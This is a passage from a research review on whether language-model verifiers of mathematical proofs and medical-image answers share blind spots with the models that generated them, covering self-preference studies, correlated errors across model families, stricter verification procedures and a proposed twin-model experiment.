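The choice of models also limits the results. The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models are missing. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller open models accept flawed proofs substantially more often than frontier models do, although the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) is at most about 10%. Some of the cross-family pairs also share an ancestor, because the "DeepSeek" models in the experiment are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own reasoning data. If common ancestry causes shared blind spots, these pairs would make the advantage of cross-family verification look smaller than it is.

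### Subtle errors or shared errors?

To build *Hard2Verify*, one of the test sets for OSVerify, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent olympiad problems to three frontier models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. Each model then judged the steps in its own solutions and in those of the other two.

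Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed biased towards its own solutions. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in them but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the flawed steps in its own solutions than in the other models'. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's flawed steps and caught a larger share of its own, which is the opposite of what you would expect from a shared blind spot. All three verifiers, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught Claude's errors most often, although Claude marked nearly every step as correct.

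Gemini's errors may therefore just be hard to see. A stronger generator usually avoids obvious mistakes, so the ones it still makes tend to be subtle. A strong model thus faces subtler errors when it verifies its own work than when it verifies a weaker model's. Comparing the two will show a difference even if the verifier has no particular difficulty detecting its own errors. This problem also affects Lu and colleagues' results, because their cross-family averages include many errors by weak models.

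The solution is to compare verifiers on the same errors. These are invented false acceptance rates for two models, A and B:

| Verifier | A's errors accepted | B's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 30% |

Model A accepts its own errors three times as often as model B's, a difference of 40 percentage points. Most of this difference arises because A's errors are harder to detect, as B also accepts more of A's errors than of its own. Comparing both models on the same errors reveals the shared blind spot. On A's errors, A's acceptance rate is 10 points higher than B's, and on B's errors, B's is 10 points higher than A's. Judging its own errors therefore raises a model's acceptance rate by about 10 points, but a test that used only A as the verifier would have put the effect at 40.

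### The same wrong answers for every verifier

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made this comparison on a large scale, using medical images rather than mathematics. Six open models that read both images and text answered questions such as what a scan shows or where a finding lies, drawn from five datasets. The researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one in a fresh context, without telling them which model had written it.

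They then fitted a statistical model of the odds that a verifier accepts a wrong answer. In simplified form, it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})}=a_{\text{verifier}}+b_{\text{generator}}+c_{\text{dataset}}+d_{\text{verifier}}\,[\text{same model}].$$

The first term accounts for verifiers that accept almost anything, and the second accounts for generators whose errors are hard to see. The last term applies only when a verifier judges its own answer, and it measures the blind spot that the verifier and generator share. The full version also accounts for differences between questions.

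All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a verifier accepts half of other models' wrong answers, these ratios mean that it accepts about 70% and 90% of its own comparable ones, respectively.

To test whether the verifiers simply favoured their own answers, right or wrong, Jin and colleagues had them judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The verifiers favoured their own correct answers over other models' correct ones, but on average the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. This extra preference was clear in only three of the six models, so general self-preference may explain much of the effect in the others.

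Another experiment tested whether seeing the answer had misled the verifier. The models solved the question again with the earlier wrong answer hidden. In 76% to 79% of cases, depending on the analysis, they gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it, and they were right only about 8% of the time. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from a stable false belief about the image, which a fresh context can't correct.

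The odds ratios probably don't carry over to mathematical proofs. In these tests the verifier judges a short answer, and its own wrong answer is by definition the one it gave when it was shown the image. If it verifies by answering the question again, it will tend to accept that answer. A proof shows its intermediate steps, which gives a verifier many more places to detect an error. The models were also small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The method does carry over, and it distinguishes errors that a verifier misses because they are subtle from errors it misses because they are its own.

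### Preference or plain uncertainty?

Studies of models that compare two answers have tested more directly whether models prefer their own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to distinguish deserved self-preference from harmful self-preference. On 500 MATH problems, strong models mostly favoured their own solutions because those solutions were right. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own solution 86% of the time. In such cases, stronger models chose their own solutions more often than weaker ones did, though they were wrong less often overall. Judges that wrote a long chain of reasoning before the verdict did so less often.

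Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that such figures mix preference with uncertainty. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's preference changed.

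Much of the apparent self-preference disappeared once it was measured against how the models judged other models' inferior answers. On reading comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than for other models' inferior answers. Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own with an average probability of 33.5%, but favoured other models' slightly more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

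They also found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference once they accounted for uncertainty. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen, Wei and colleagues. Long reasoning may help a judge mainly by letting it solve problems it had got wrong, which would make any model's errors easier for it to recognise. For a generative verifier, that would be as useful as removing a bias, but critiques would help least on problems the model can't solve even with long reasoning.

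Most of this evidence comes from tasks that involve choosing between two answers, while a proof verifier usually judges one proof at a time. *SVSR* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and text, suggests the method of checking also matters. Models that checked an answer by deriving it again were strongly biased towards calling it correct. When they tried to derive a contradiction from the answer instead, their verdicts were more balanced but less accurate overall.

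### Errors that different families share

Switching to a verifier from another model family removes a shared error only if the new model doesn't make it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions. With three wrong options, two models guessing at random would agree a third of the time when both were wrong. The tested models agreed substantially more often than that, and one pair of closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or architecture, which supports using a verifier from another family. But it was also higher for more accurate models, so the benefit of choosing a different family could shrink as models improve.

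Some of this agreement occurs because a question has one especially tempting wrong option, regardless of what the two models have in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by also measuring how often the remaining models pick the same wrong answer. This correction serves the same purpose as Jin and colleagues' term for errors that are hard for everyone.

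Models can also repeat a shared error consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 graduate-level science questions repeatedly. All four got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong option, each tended to repeat it across attempts. The sample is too small to establish how often this happens, but it shows why agreement between two companies' models doesn't prove that an answer is right.

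However, how often models give the same wrong answers is only an indirect guide to how useful they would be as each other's verifiers. A model that would have made the same mistake might still notice it in a written proof. VerifierBench's error analysis suggests that a model can also avoid an error in its own proofs but miss it in someone else's.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested several verifiers on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them flawed. Three simple verifiers based on GPT-5.4 accepted flawed proofs, and their results were the same in every trial, so random slips can't explain the errors. One of the accepted proofs was attributed to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, so using a verifier from a different model family didn't prevent the error in that case. A more elaborate system, which checks each step and confirms suspected flaws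 before reporting them, found the fatal flaw in all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. One of the simple verifiers had also checked the proofs sentence by sentence, so dividing up the text was not enough on its own.

### When models do catch their own errors

Several results show that models can catch some of their own errors. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps that a model wrote correctly with the share that it later judged accurately. The two shares would be equal for a verifier that accepted every step, because it would be right about all the correct steps and wrong about all the flawed ones. On most problems the second share was higher, which means that the model rejected more flawed steps than correct ones.

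Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier helped a generator with the same base model solve more problems than an untrained verifier did. Its teacher had access to reference solutions, so the training may have corrected some errors in the verifier's knowledge. A verifier trained only on its own judgements has no such source of correct information.

The strongest evidence on research-level proofs comes from *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source system that tries to prove new results without human help. In the earliest attempts, the same model wrote and verified proofs in separate calls. The verifier often missed subtle flaws, and An and colleagues attribute this to the two roles having the same reasoning tendencies. They don't report how many flaws it missed or compare it with a different model on the same proofs, so the flaws may just have been hard to find.

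They then gave the verifier a stricter procedure. The verifier first compares the proved statement with the original problem word by word, since models sometimes prove an easier version. It looks up every cited theorem and checks that the source contains it and that its conditions hold. The generator has to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, and the verifier looks for difficult steps left unmarked. The verifier checks the mathematics line by line only if the proof passes the checks of its structure and sources.

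With GPT-5.5 used for both generation and verification, this verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. If most of the other 197 proofs were flawed, a verifier that accepted even 5% of flawed proofs would have accepted about ten of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 has a large blind spot in both roles.

Many of the 17 proofs probably concern the same few problems, since An and colleagues fully solved only five of their 18 research projects. Even if the proofs were independent, 17 would be too few to rule out an error rate as high as 16% among accepted proofs. The experts may also have missed errors, and nobody measured how many sound proofs the verifier rejected. An and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

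Jin and colleagues found something similar with medical images. In their method, MirageCheck, the model answers a question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers disagree, it turns the disagreement into a narrow question about the image. A fresh pass answers that question without seeing either answer, and its observation decides whether the first answer stands. With this method, models that had accepted about 73% of their own wrong answers accepted 40%. Average balanced accuracy rose from about 55.5% to 61.2%, so the drop in accepted wrong answers came partly from better judgement and partly from rejecting more answers, right or wrong.

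In both cases, the model did better when it had to answer specific questions than when it gave an overall judgment. The narrow questions may bring out knowledge that the model had but didn't use. That would help with a preference for familiar reasoning, and with false beliefs that contradict something else the model has learned. It wouldn't help if the two passes of MirageCheck gave the same wrong answer, because there would be no disagreement to examine.

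### An experiment on shared weights

Lu and colleagues, Hard2Verify, *Verification Mirage* and *QED* didn't test a generator and verifier that were trained together the way DeepSeekMath-V2's were. Joint training could make blind spots worse, because the verifier's rewards influence which errors the generator makes, or reduce them, because the verifier trains on those errors. Sareen and colleagues found that a separate verifier was about as accurate as one that shared the generator's weights, but they used problems with known answers and didn't compare the two on each generator's own errors.

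A direct test could start with one base model and train two copies, A and B, to write and judge proofs. Both copies would use the same method, problems and expert labels, but different random seeds. A third model, C, would come from another family and be about as good at writing proofs. The test would then have four steps:

1. All three models write proofs for the same new problems. Experts mark each proof and record the first fatal error.
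2. An editor makes a second version of each flawed proof in a different style, and an expert confirms that the error is still there.
3. Each model judges every proof 16 times in a fresh context, without knowing who wrote it. The researchers set each model's threshold so that all three accept the same share of correct proofs.
4. The researchers compare how often the three models accept the same flawed proof.

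If A and B each accept their own errors more often than the other model does, then using the same weights to generate and verify matters, because A and B are alike in almost everything else. A developer could reduce the problem by training a second copy as the verifier. If A and B accept each other's errors as readily as their own while C rejects them, the blind spots come from the common base model or training data, and only a verifier that has less in common with the generator would help. If C accepts them too, the errors are hard to detect for reasons mostly unrelated to which model made them.

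The other comparisons would help identify the cause. Extra passes can deal with an error that a model catches on 8 of 16 passes, but an error it misses on all 16 suggests a false belief. If a model rejects the restyled version of a proof much more often than the original, it was probably responding to the original's familiar style.

The test needs a manageable number of proofs. Suppose that for 20% of the flawed proofs by A and B, only the model that wrote the proof accepts it, and that for 10%, only its twin does. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would then require about 230 flawed proofs, or somewhat more if several concern the same problem. For comparison, *AdvancedMathBench* reports that experts annotated 888 proofs for VerifierBench. Repeating the test after each round of training would show whether the gap between A and B grows as each generator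 learns from its own verifier.
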